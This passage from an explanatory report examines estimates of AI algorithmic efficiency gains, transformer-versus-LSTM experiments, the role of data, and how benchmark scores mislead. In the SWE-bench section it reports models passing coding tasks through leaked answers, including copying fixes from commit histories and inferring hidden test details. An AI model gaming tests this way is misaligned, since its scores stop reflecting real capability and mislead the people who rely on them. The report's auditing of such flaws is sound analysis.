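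The estimate of k therefore rests on twelve models from one company, and it differs across the three model families. Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for the two older families. A lower k means that extra compute helps less, so more of the observed progress is attributed to better methods. The Llama 3.1 value implies a 20-fold yearly gain, while the older families' values imply fivefold and fourfold gains. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference and trust the Llama 3.1 figure less. Across all three families, the estimates with their error margins range from 1-fold, meaning no gain, to 50-fold.

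Other treatments of the same data change the central estimate almost as much. An ordinary regression on compute and date gives 20-fold a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. Estimating k from all models together gives 2.7-fold, which is probably too low. Models with more compute also tend to be newer, so the estimate of k includes some of the effect of better methods. Tracking the model with the least training compute at fixed capability levels gives estimates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. Comparing models released close together can be badly misleading. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar capability and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

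### Catching up with an old capability

Scher, whose analysis MIRI published, used only the fixed-capability method. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. At every fifth point on the index, he fitted a line through the models that successively set a new low for the compute used to reach that level. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute a year. A mean that gave more weight to levels he considered more reliable was 57-fold, the source of the 60 in his title. Estimates for single levels ranged from about twofold, based on two models, to about 30,000-fold.

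Errors in the compute estimates do not cancel out in this method, because a model whose compute is underestimated falsely sets a record for low compute, while an overestimate usually just keeps a model from setting one. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200-fold because of a couple of mistaken estimates. An inefficient first model also inflates the rate. Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, but no discovery made that week explains the difference.

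A commenter argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used unusually large amounts of compute, accounted for the whole result. When Scher repeated the calculation without them, the weighted mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter still thought the spread was too wide for the method to be reliable, but forecast about a 13-fold saving over the following year at one capability level. Scher's overall judgement was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

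These are rates of catching up, which can differ greatly from the rate at which better methods advance the frontier. Suppose a laboratory uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train the most capable model yet, and a year later a rival matches it with a tenth of the compute by training on the first model's answers. If the rival then used 10²⁶ FLOP with this method, it might not get much beyond the first model, because its training text came from that model. The rival also knew that the capability was achievable, and may have had published hints about how to achieve it. The compute needed to match existing models could therefore keep falling 60-fold a year even if the frontier did not advance.

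To measure progress at the frontier, a researcher would need to know what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's compute. Laboratories rarely run that experiment because they have no reason to spend a full budget on outdated methods. The family method estimates the result by extrapolating from smaller models, so its sixfold figure, though uncertain, is more directly relevant to whether frontier progress is slowing.

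### A best guess of tenfold a year

In a 2026 review of these estimates, Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. The newsletter presents its authors' opinions, not an official Epoch AI position. The reviewer, a co-author of the 2024 paper, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess could change from one day to the next.

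| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, frontier models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 57-fold; own judgement 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, own judgement) |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

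The review's main argument for fast progress is that different approaches all give estimates of several-fold gains a year. It also compares two models directly, with little need for statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, which implies a gain of twofold to fivefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three more estimates that nearly agree, with halving times of six to eight months. One is the 2024 result, another comes from prices, and the third is a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

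This agreement is weaker than it looks because Scher and the Rosetta Stone paper both use compute figures from Epoch AI, and an error there would affect both. Using updated data, the review also widens the interval for the 2024 estimate to 1.5-fold to 64-fold, with the centre unchanged at about threefold.

Unlike the threefold figure from 2024, the tenfold figure from 2026 includes post-training and is based on benchmark scores instead of text prediction, so the increase does not show that algorithmic progress has accelerated. These estimates cannot show a recent slowdown either, because no one has applied a single consistent method to successive years up to 2026.

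### Dividing the credit

In the model from the opening section, capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. If compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor a, compute's share of the growth is

ln c / (ln c + ln a)

When compute grows fivefold a year, ln c is 1.61. If efficiency improves threefold a year, ln a is 1.10, and compute accounts for 1.61/2.71, or 59%, of the growth. The table repeats the calculation for other rates. Its last column shows how much yearly progress would fall if spending stopped growing and compute increased only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which grows 1.49-fold a year.

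| Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share of logarithmic growth | Fall in yearly progress if compute grows only 1.49-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 70% | 53% |
| 3-fold | 59% | 45% |
| 10-fold | 41% | 31% |
| 50-fold | 29% | 22% |

All four rows lie within the 80% interval of Epoch AI's review. If investors stop paying for larger runs, progress would halve according to the first row and fall by about a fifth according to the last. People who agree about chips, power and budgets can still disagree about the slowdown, because the split depends on the least certain number in the calculation.

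The last column also assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same pace with less compute. Laboratories need compute to test new methods, and some innovations save more in larger training runs, so the actual losses could be greater.

### Differences between laboratories

The 2024 regression makes efficiency depend only on the date, as if every laboratory had equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller trials. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the gains from methods to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good methods instead let laboratories succeed with less data, the estimate is too high.

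Whitfill simulated both cases with a true efficiency gain of 45% a year. The regression estimated a gain of 16.5% when the correlation between a laboratory's quality and its use of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact values depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill also makes a first guess at the actual error. In experiments that hold methods fixed, the exponent on data, β, is about 0.37, whereas the 2024 regression estimated it at about 0.04. The rate of progress is estimated by dividing by β, so a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. The compute needed to reach a given loss would then halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months.

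That guess probably goes too far, because the two exponents describe different things. The preferred version of the 2024 formula leaves out E, the irreducible loss. If a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible, then with an exponent of 0.37, 1% more data cuts the remaining 0.3 by 0.37%, or 0.056% of the total loss. A formula without E would therefore give an exponent of about 0.056 even if every laboratory were equally good. The yearly term in the numerator would shrink in the same proportion, leaving the rate almost unchanged. Ho and colleagues report that including E made no practical difference to their halving time. Whitfill's general objection still holds, because nobody knows the direction or strength of the selection.

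### Post-training and tuned benchmarks

Most analysts leave out the compute used in post-training. This matters little for older models, and Scher believes that post-training adds less than 10% to the compute of the vast majority of models he used. It could matter a lot for a model such as Grok 4, which used a great deal of RL. If a newer model's true compute is twice the recorded figure, an apparent tenfold reduction in compute is really fivefold. The 2024 estimate instead understates progress, because it ignores post-training altogether and so leaves out any gains developers have made there, including those from reasoning.

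A developer can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which raises its score without improving its other work as much. The Rosetta Stone paper tested for this by comparing benchmarks for which at least one major laboratory had reported results with those for which none had. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

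Even this small a difference would matter for efficiency estimates. At the team's average k of 0.168, a gain of 0.12 units is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.12/0.168), or about two. If the whole gain had appeared within one year, it would have made a true threefold improvement in efficiency look sixfold. The comparison also cannot detect tuning that helps with benchmarks in general but not with ordinary work.

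### Better data and distillation

The blogger Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from better data. In his experience, few changes in method had a massive effect in the preceding three years. He makes an exception for RL on tasks with checkable answers and for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and RL, but notes that both depend heavily on their data. He considers most other changes, such as better ways of dividing a model into specialised parts, minor compared with better data.

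In its review, Epoch AI finds this largely convincing. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so if efficiency had improved tenfold a year, its methods would be about a million times as efficient. The two designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Over the same period, developers moved from training on lightly filtered web pages to training on heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models and aimed at the tasks the developers wanted to improve. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

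The review cites DistilBERT as an example of distillation. This small model kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, and took only 3% as much compute to train. Training both models took 103% of BERT's compute, so the saving of more than thirtyfold applies only to those who already have the teacher, as laboratories that are catching up usually do.

Distillation does not seem to explain all of the measured efficiency gains. The Rosetta Stone paper excludes distilled models from its sixfold estimate and gets about fivefold when it includes them. This test is weak because laboratories often do not say whether they distilled a model, so some of the remaining models may be distilled too. Data aimed at particular tasks should also improve benchmark scores more than text prediction on Wikipedia, the measure in the 2024 paper.

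*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, makes a more direct comparison by training small models to separate the effect of better public datasets from that of public advances in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2. The oldest dataset, from 2019, had only about 9 billion tokens, and the newer ones were far larger and more carefully filtered. Better data accounted for most of the improvement, though the article warns against concluding that the work on models mattered much less. A small-scale test could miss design changes that help mainly in large runs.

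The usual definition of algorithmic efficiency includes better data, so Millidge's argument bears on how long the measured rate might last rather than on the rate itself. A better training method costs little to reuse once published, whereas a company has to keep buying or generating data for each new kind of task. The commentator who shared Millidge's essay on a forum expects data to run out between 2028 and 2031 and progress to disappoint after that. Synthetic text may postpone this, but if a larger model generates the text, slower growth in compute would eventually slow efficiency gains too.

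## Training experiments on architectures and methods

An experiment can change one thing at a time, unlike the statistical estimates. To test an innovation, researchers train one series of models with it and another without it, at several levels of compute, and tune the training settings separately for each series. They then compare how much compute each series needed to reach a chosen level of error. If the old method needed 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the new one 2 × 10¹⁷, the innovation has a compute-equivalent gain of four at that level of error.

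Repeating the comparison at other levels of training compute shows whether an innovation saves the same fraction of compute in runs of any size or is scale-dependent, saving a larger fraction in larger runs. The regressions in the previous section mostly assume constant gains.

### Ablations of single components

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had inferred from published models. They began with ablations, which test how much worse a system performs without one of its components. Starting from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component at a time with an older one, retuned the size of the training steps, and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all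 of them achieved.

| Newer component | What it does | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimiser | Computes each adjustment to the parameters | 1.87-fold (1.67 in a 2026 revision) |
| Normalisation before each layer, not after | Keeps values inside the network in a stable range | 1.87-fold |
| Rotary position encoding | Represents each token's place in the text | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation | Transforms values within a layer | 1.17-fold |
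| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Varies the size of adjustments during training | Under 1.05-fold |

Multiplying such figures overstates the combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to approximate the 2017 transformer, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.43-fold loss predicted from the separate ablations. This is probably because the components of each design work well together, so one old component in a new model does more harm than a full set of old ones. The team also noticed that papers proposing an innovation report larger gains than later papers that compare several.

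### From LSTMs to transformers

The large gain came from the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back directly at every earlier token. The team trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. For the LSTMs, they followed a strong recipe from 2017 but left out a safeguard against memorisation that turned out to hurt performance.

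Epoch AI gives the transformer's advantage as 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the gain grows as a power of compute, these two points determine the exponent:

x = ln(26/6.3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.42

From 10¹⁵ to 10²³ FLOP, the gain would then rise to 6.3 × (10⁸)^0.42, or about 14,000-fold. A power law would be expected if the reducible error of each design follows a scaling law with its own exponent. The gain then grows with the transformer's compute raised to κ_T/κ_L − 1, where κ_T and κ_L are the exponents of the transformer and the LSTM. The revised paper reports κ_T = 0.093 and κ_L = 0.067, so the gain's exponent is about 0.39. The transformer with four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so updating those components barely changed the slope.

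The paper originally put the total gain at 21,400-fold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, its estimate of frontier compute in 2025. Replacing LSTMs with early transformers contributed 846-fold, and a better balance between model size and data (Chinchilla scaling) contributed nearly tenfold. Everything else contributed about 2.5-fold, most of it from an assumed doubling for mixture-of-experts designs. Because the gains multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms. The transformer accounts for about 68% of the total, Chinchilla scaling for 23% and the rest for 9%. For 2012 to 2023, the original total was 6,930-fold, about a third of the 22,000-fold estimate, and the revised total is 3,360-fold.

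These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. The transformer runs reached about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so Epoch AI describes the paper as "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. The LSTM extrapolation covers more than six orders of magnitude, because those runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP in the version Epoch AI reviewed. The 26-fold figure also seems to be partly an extrapolation, since an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶. The fit used only runs above 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the LSTM's slope comes from runs spanning less than one order of magnitude of compute.

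A modest error in that slope would greatly change the estimate. In the revised paper, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the 2023 total from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold, even when the gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP stays fixed. Better tuning might also improve the LSTM, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how LSTMs scale. A study of speech models that they cite found a steeper slope for transformers, but another study, of designs that mix transformers and LSTMs, found little difference in how error fell with more data. There is good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale and outweighs the smaller innovations they tested, but the size of that advantage at 10²³ FLOP is much less certain. Estimating it for recent models requires extrapolating even further, since Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

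### Chinchilla and mixture-of-experts

In a 2020 paper on scaling laws, OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, and they applied this finding to train a model called Chinchilla. Later researchers traced OpenAI's mistake to the small size of its experiments and to details of how it counted parameters and started its training runs.

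Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction without training any models, by assuming that DeepMind's formula was right and working out how much compute the 2020 rule wasted. With their constants, a run of 10²³ FLOP would use about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens under the rule, but 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens under the formula. Following the formula would reach the same loss as the rule with about a seventh of the compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP the two give nearly the same result, which helps explain why the error went unnoticed until training runs had grown.

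The calculation probably overstates what developers gained in practice, because they did not follow the 2020 rule exactly. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. By the same formula, the best balance of parameters and training tokens would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about three, compared with eleven for a model that used the same compute as GPT-3 but followed the rule strictly.

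A mixture-of-experts model contains many specialised blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, so the model can have more parameters without using more compute per token. The paper takes its assumed twofold gain from other researchers' work, and this figure may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ in size, but in both studies the gain increases with compute. If both studies are right, mixture-of-experts, the largest innovation whose gain the paper treated as constant, is also scale-dependent.

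### The effect of slower compute growth

When efficiency gains depend on scale, measured algorithmic progress can continue without new ideas. An unchanged mixture-of-experts transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises 63% a year if compute grows at its historical rate of 4.2-fold a year. The paper assumes that the same model is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every scale, so the yearly gain against that baseline is zero. If compute grew only 1.49-fold a year, the rate at which chips improve per dollar, the yearly gain relative to the LSTM would fall to about 15%.

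This changes the estimate of what would happen if investors stopped paying for larger runs. In the previous section's example, efficiency improves threefold a year while compute growth falls from fivefold to 1.49-fold a year, which reduces yearly progress by 45% if the efficiency gain is unaffected. If half of that gain, measured in logarithms, comes from running existing methods at larger scale, progress falls by 60%, and if all of it does, by 75%.

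Forethought makes a similar comparison using the original paper's numbers. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 is 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and the doubling time is about 13 months instead of seven. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the transformer, so even the slower rate is a poor guide to progress in years without a comparable invention.

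There are reasons not to expect the worst case. Forethought points out that experiments possible with today's compute may reveal methods that earlier researchers could not notice, so the past rate of progress at fixed compute could also underestimate the future rate. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the year before its review while training compute grew little. Scale-dependent methods cannot explain an improvement without an increase in scale, and Epoch AI considers better data a more likely cause.

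### Data, other methods and post-training

The Gundlach experiments did not test changes in data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* partly fills this gap by combining each of seven model recipes with each of seven public datasets, with one recipe and one dataset for every year from 2019 to 2025. The models were trained with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different datasets are not comparable. At the largest budget, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

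Multiplied together, these gains would come to about 44-fold, but the 2025 recipe and dataset combined improved on the 2019 pair by only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. As in the ablations, separate gains overstate the total. The yearly rate is also about half the threefold estimate from published models. Some of that difference may be due to scale, since small tests can miss gains from architectural changes. Larger scale may, however, reduce the gains from better data. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering text helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

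Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher, makes a broader estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Apart from the transformer and Chinchilla, he attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, to changes in the learning algorithm. He allows up to threefold for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold for the other components that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and about twofold for methods they left out. He puts methods for handling long texts in a separate category because he has no good way to quantify their value.

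As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It cost about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold reduction. He divides this into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the hardware, and eightfold from data. Only the total was observed, and he chose the parts to fit it. Still, his guesses of fivefold for algorithms and eightfold for data are fairly close to the 3.7-fold and 12-fold from the grid experiment seven months later.

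Commenters persuaded Byrnes to change several figures. His first version put the algorithmic gain at only three- to fivefold. One commenter listed more than a dozen methods from recent Chinese models that the Gundlach experiments had not covered, including an optimiser called Muon that may give a twofold gain on its own. Gundlach replied that these methods came after the period the paper set out to explain. The same commenter objected to Byrnes's original allowance of up to 20-fold for hardware-specific software. Large training runs reached 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019 and only about 40% in 2024. Engineers did a lot of work in between, but much of it went into keeping efficiency from falling as clusters grew.

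Post-training is a more serious omission for anyone applying these results to current models. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and obtained 18 months of improvement from post-training alone. If that is right, an experiment measuring pre-training loss would have found no progress in OpenAI's flagship models in that time. Forethought suspects that RL is scale-dependent too, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reinforce its successful attempts, and small models plateau at a lower level of performance. No one has published a curve for RL comparable to the one for transformers and LSTMs.

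### The search for a successor to the transformer

If one architecture accounts for most of the measured gain, another might produce a similar gain. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks human-level AI requires a new one. The *Transformer* article "Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough" describes his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA model converts what it observes into a compact internal description and predicts how that description will change. It doesn't have to predict every pixel or word, so it can ignore irrelevant or unpredictable details. LeCun wants to combine it with a system that acts and learns from the results. An agent could then simulate the consequences of several actions before choosing one, which might let it learn from far less experience than trial and error requires.

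Some experimental evidence supports this. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move specified objects that it hadn't seen before. This robotics result doesn't show that JEPA could do an LLM's work, or that its performance would improve faster with compute than an LLM's. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, is working on more general versions of JEPA. Other companies are pursuing RL with little or no human-written training data, and several large laboratories are building world models, which learn to predict how an environment responds to actions.

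Ilya Sutskever's position is even harder to test. In a November 2025 interview, he repeated his view that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion but the public knows little else about it. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working.

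Sam Altman defends scaling LLMs even though he bet on a new architecture in 2026, which Marcus read as a retreat. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports that he told a Stanford audience in June that betting against the scaling of LLMs "feels quite misguided". His position therefore differs from LeCun's, and it is consistent to expect gains from both scaling and a new architecture. OpenAI is also funding the search for one. *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google in June to lead OpenAI's architecture research.

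The alternatives already in commercial use keep much of the transformer. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, gives the examples of Jamba and Qwen3-Next, which combine the transformer's attention mechanism with state-space layers. Like an LSTM, these layers carry forward a summary of fixed size, so long texts take less compute to process. Dubach says such hybrids process three times as much text in the same time. That helps companies running the models, but it doesn't show whether the design needs less training compute to reach a given capability.

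To show that a new architecture's advantage over the transformer grows with scale, as the transformer's did over the LSTM, researchers would have to train both at several scales. Small tests can mislead in either direction. If the LSTM comparison is extended to smaller scales, the transformer's advantage disappears at about 10¹³ FLOP, so a test at that scale might have led researchers to discard the transformer. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A convincing test therefore takes large training runs, which few groups outside the leading companies can afford.

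## Individual benchmarks and how their scores mislead

The training experiments compared methods by how well small models predicted text or answered fairly easy questions. Claims about what the leading models can do rest mostly on benchmark scores. A score cannot exceed 100%, so steady improvement can look like a slowdown.

Suppose all the questions on a test are equally hard. A simple model from the theory of examinations gives the chance of answering one correctly as

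p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is ability and b is difficulty, both in units called logits. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by about 2.7. If ability starts two logits below the test's difficulty and rises by one logit a year, the score goes 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 7, although ability grows at the same rate throughout.

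A new, harder test produces the opposite illusion. The table adds one that is four logits harder.

| Year | Old test | Gain (points) | New test | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | – | 0.2% | – |
| 1 | 27% | 15 | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 23 | 1.8% | 1 |
| 3 | 73% | 23 | 5% | 3 |
| 4 | 88% | 15 | 12% | 7 |
| 5 | 95% | 7 | 27% | 15 |
| 6 | 98% | 3 | 50% | 23 |

Anyone who switches tests in year 5 will see the yearly gain go from 7 points to 23 and may well report a breakthrough.

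Scores on coding benchmarks have also risen at very different rates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on that test rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. On a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The gap between two models can also depend heavily on the benchmark. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Astra beats its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.4 points on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond and by 42 points on a newer science test.

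### Saturation: FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the hardest of which would take a specialist days. A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits an answer, which a program checks. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports a best score of about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

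Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026, between the two scores, the institute corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 more. The model that scored the early 5% had solved two or three problems. Even if it had also found the right answers to all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored only about a third on the new set. The corrections therefore explain at most about 30 of the 93 points gained.

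At 97.6%, however, the test has little room left to measure improvement. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public and Epoch AI scores models on the rest, so Astra evidently solved 40 of 41. In the model above, that puts its ability 3.7 logits above the test's difficulty. With one more failure the figure would be 3.0, and with one more success it would have no upper limit. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, but its Tier 4 score could be at most 2.4 points higher. GPT-6 Astra is also close to the maximum on the first two ARC-AGI tests, which are collections of visual puzzles, with scores of 98.5% and 95.0%. Flat scores on any of these tests from now on would not be evidence that progress has slowed.

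### Harness: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to figure out the goal and how the game works, and the test compares the number of actions this takes with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores differ because of the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The run with the higher score also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. With reasoning effort set to "low", Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter harness.

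OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. A footnote mentions Astra's harness, but many news reports left it out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol was scored in the Standard harness and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Astra still does much better than Sol when both use the Standard harness, but the gain is 55 points instead of 92. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that Sol did far better with its reasoning preserved. If the tripling applied to the 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23% in OpenAI's harness, and Astra's gain there would be about 77 points.

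ARC Prize now publishes both results because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter comes closer to what a customer can get. Either could track progress over time if the harness stays the same.

Limits on the length of a test can mislead just as much. OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on long jobs at a computer, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists scores for runs of at most 150 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 got 20.3% and GPT-5.5 got 46.7%. With a 500-step limit, the benchmark's developers measured nearly equal scores of 49.1% and 49.5%. The lower limit cut Opus off because it took one action per step and needed 318 steps for an average job, while GPT-5.5 bundled several actions into each step.

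### Faulty items and leaked answers: SWE-bench

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a real software project. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies tests it cannot see. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had engineers select 500 problems from the original set in 2024, with three independent reviews of each.

In its later audit, OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found 59.4% materially flawed. Of the 138 problems, 35.5% had tests that required details a correct solution need not have. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description. Another 18.8% had tests for features that were not in the description.

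These percentages apply to the hardest quarter of the benchmark. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the full 500. If models could never pass them legitimately, the real ceiling was about 84%, and the best score of 80.9% was already close to it. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 logits measured against a ceiling of 100%, but about 1.25 logits measured against 84%. Much of the apparent plateau in coding could therefore have come from flaws in the test.

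Leaked answers raise scores. The projects are public, so their repairs can end up in training text. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, and all three, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce some original repairs or problem descriptions in detail. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention, and the software version that had introduced it. The audit does not show whether leaked answers raised scores more than faulty tests lowered them.

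OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Some months later, OpenAI audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. An automated pipeline flagged 200 tasks (27%) as broken and human engineers flagged 249 (34%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, had earlier found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This independent support is useful because OpenAI sells models that compete on these rankings.

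If the engineers are right, the best score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, is too high. They found faults in 34% of tasks, but for 9.4% of all tasks the main fault was weak tests, which let bad solutions pass. That leaves about 25% of tasks on which a good solution would probably fail, so the highest score should be about 75%. Unless the engineers were too strict, some models passed by guessing what the hidden tests required or by already knowing the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

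Audits are still finding errors in older tests. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes work by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The 63 wrong keys are only 1.2% of the items, but leading models' scores on a saturated test often differ by about that much.

One way to check for leaked answers is to test models on new questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. It scored 39.0% on a version OpenAI built from 20 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Prior exposure may explain part of that gap, but the new items could also be harder, and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions.

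### Scoring rule: OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0 (2026)*, from XLANG Lab and collaborators, describes 108 office and professional jobs that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, an agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, while new emails arrive. Each job has about 27 checkpoints. An agent earns partial credit for each checkpoint it passes, but it must pass all of them to fully complete the job.

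Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the developers' own runs, scoring 54.8% with partial credit but fully completing only 20.6% of the jobs. On an older version of the benchmark, with jobs of about two minutes, it completes 83.5%. An article could accurately cite any of these three numbers as the model's score at using a computer.

Later results come mostly from companies testing their own systems. *Qwen-CUA (2026)* gives both scores for Alibaba's agents. The leaderboard site Steel.dev collects others, including those of Simular, a company that helped develop the benchmark.

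| System | Full completion | Partial credit | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Benchmark's developers |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | Benchmark's developers |
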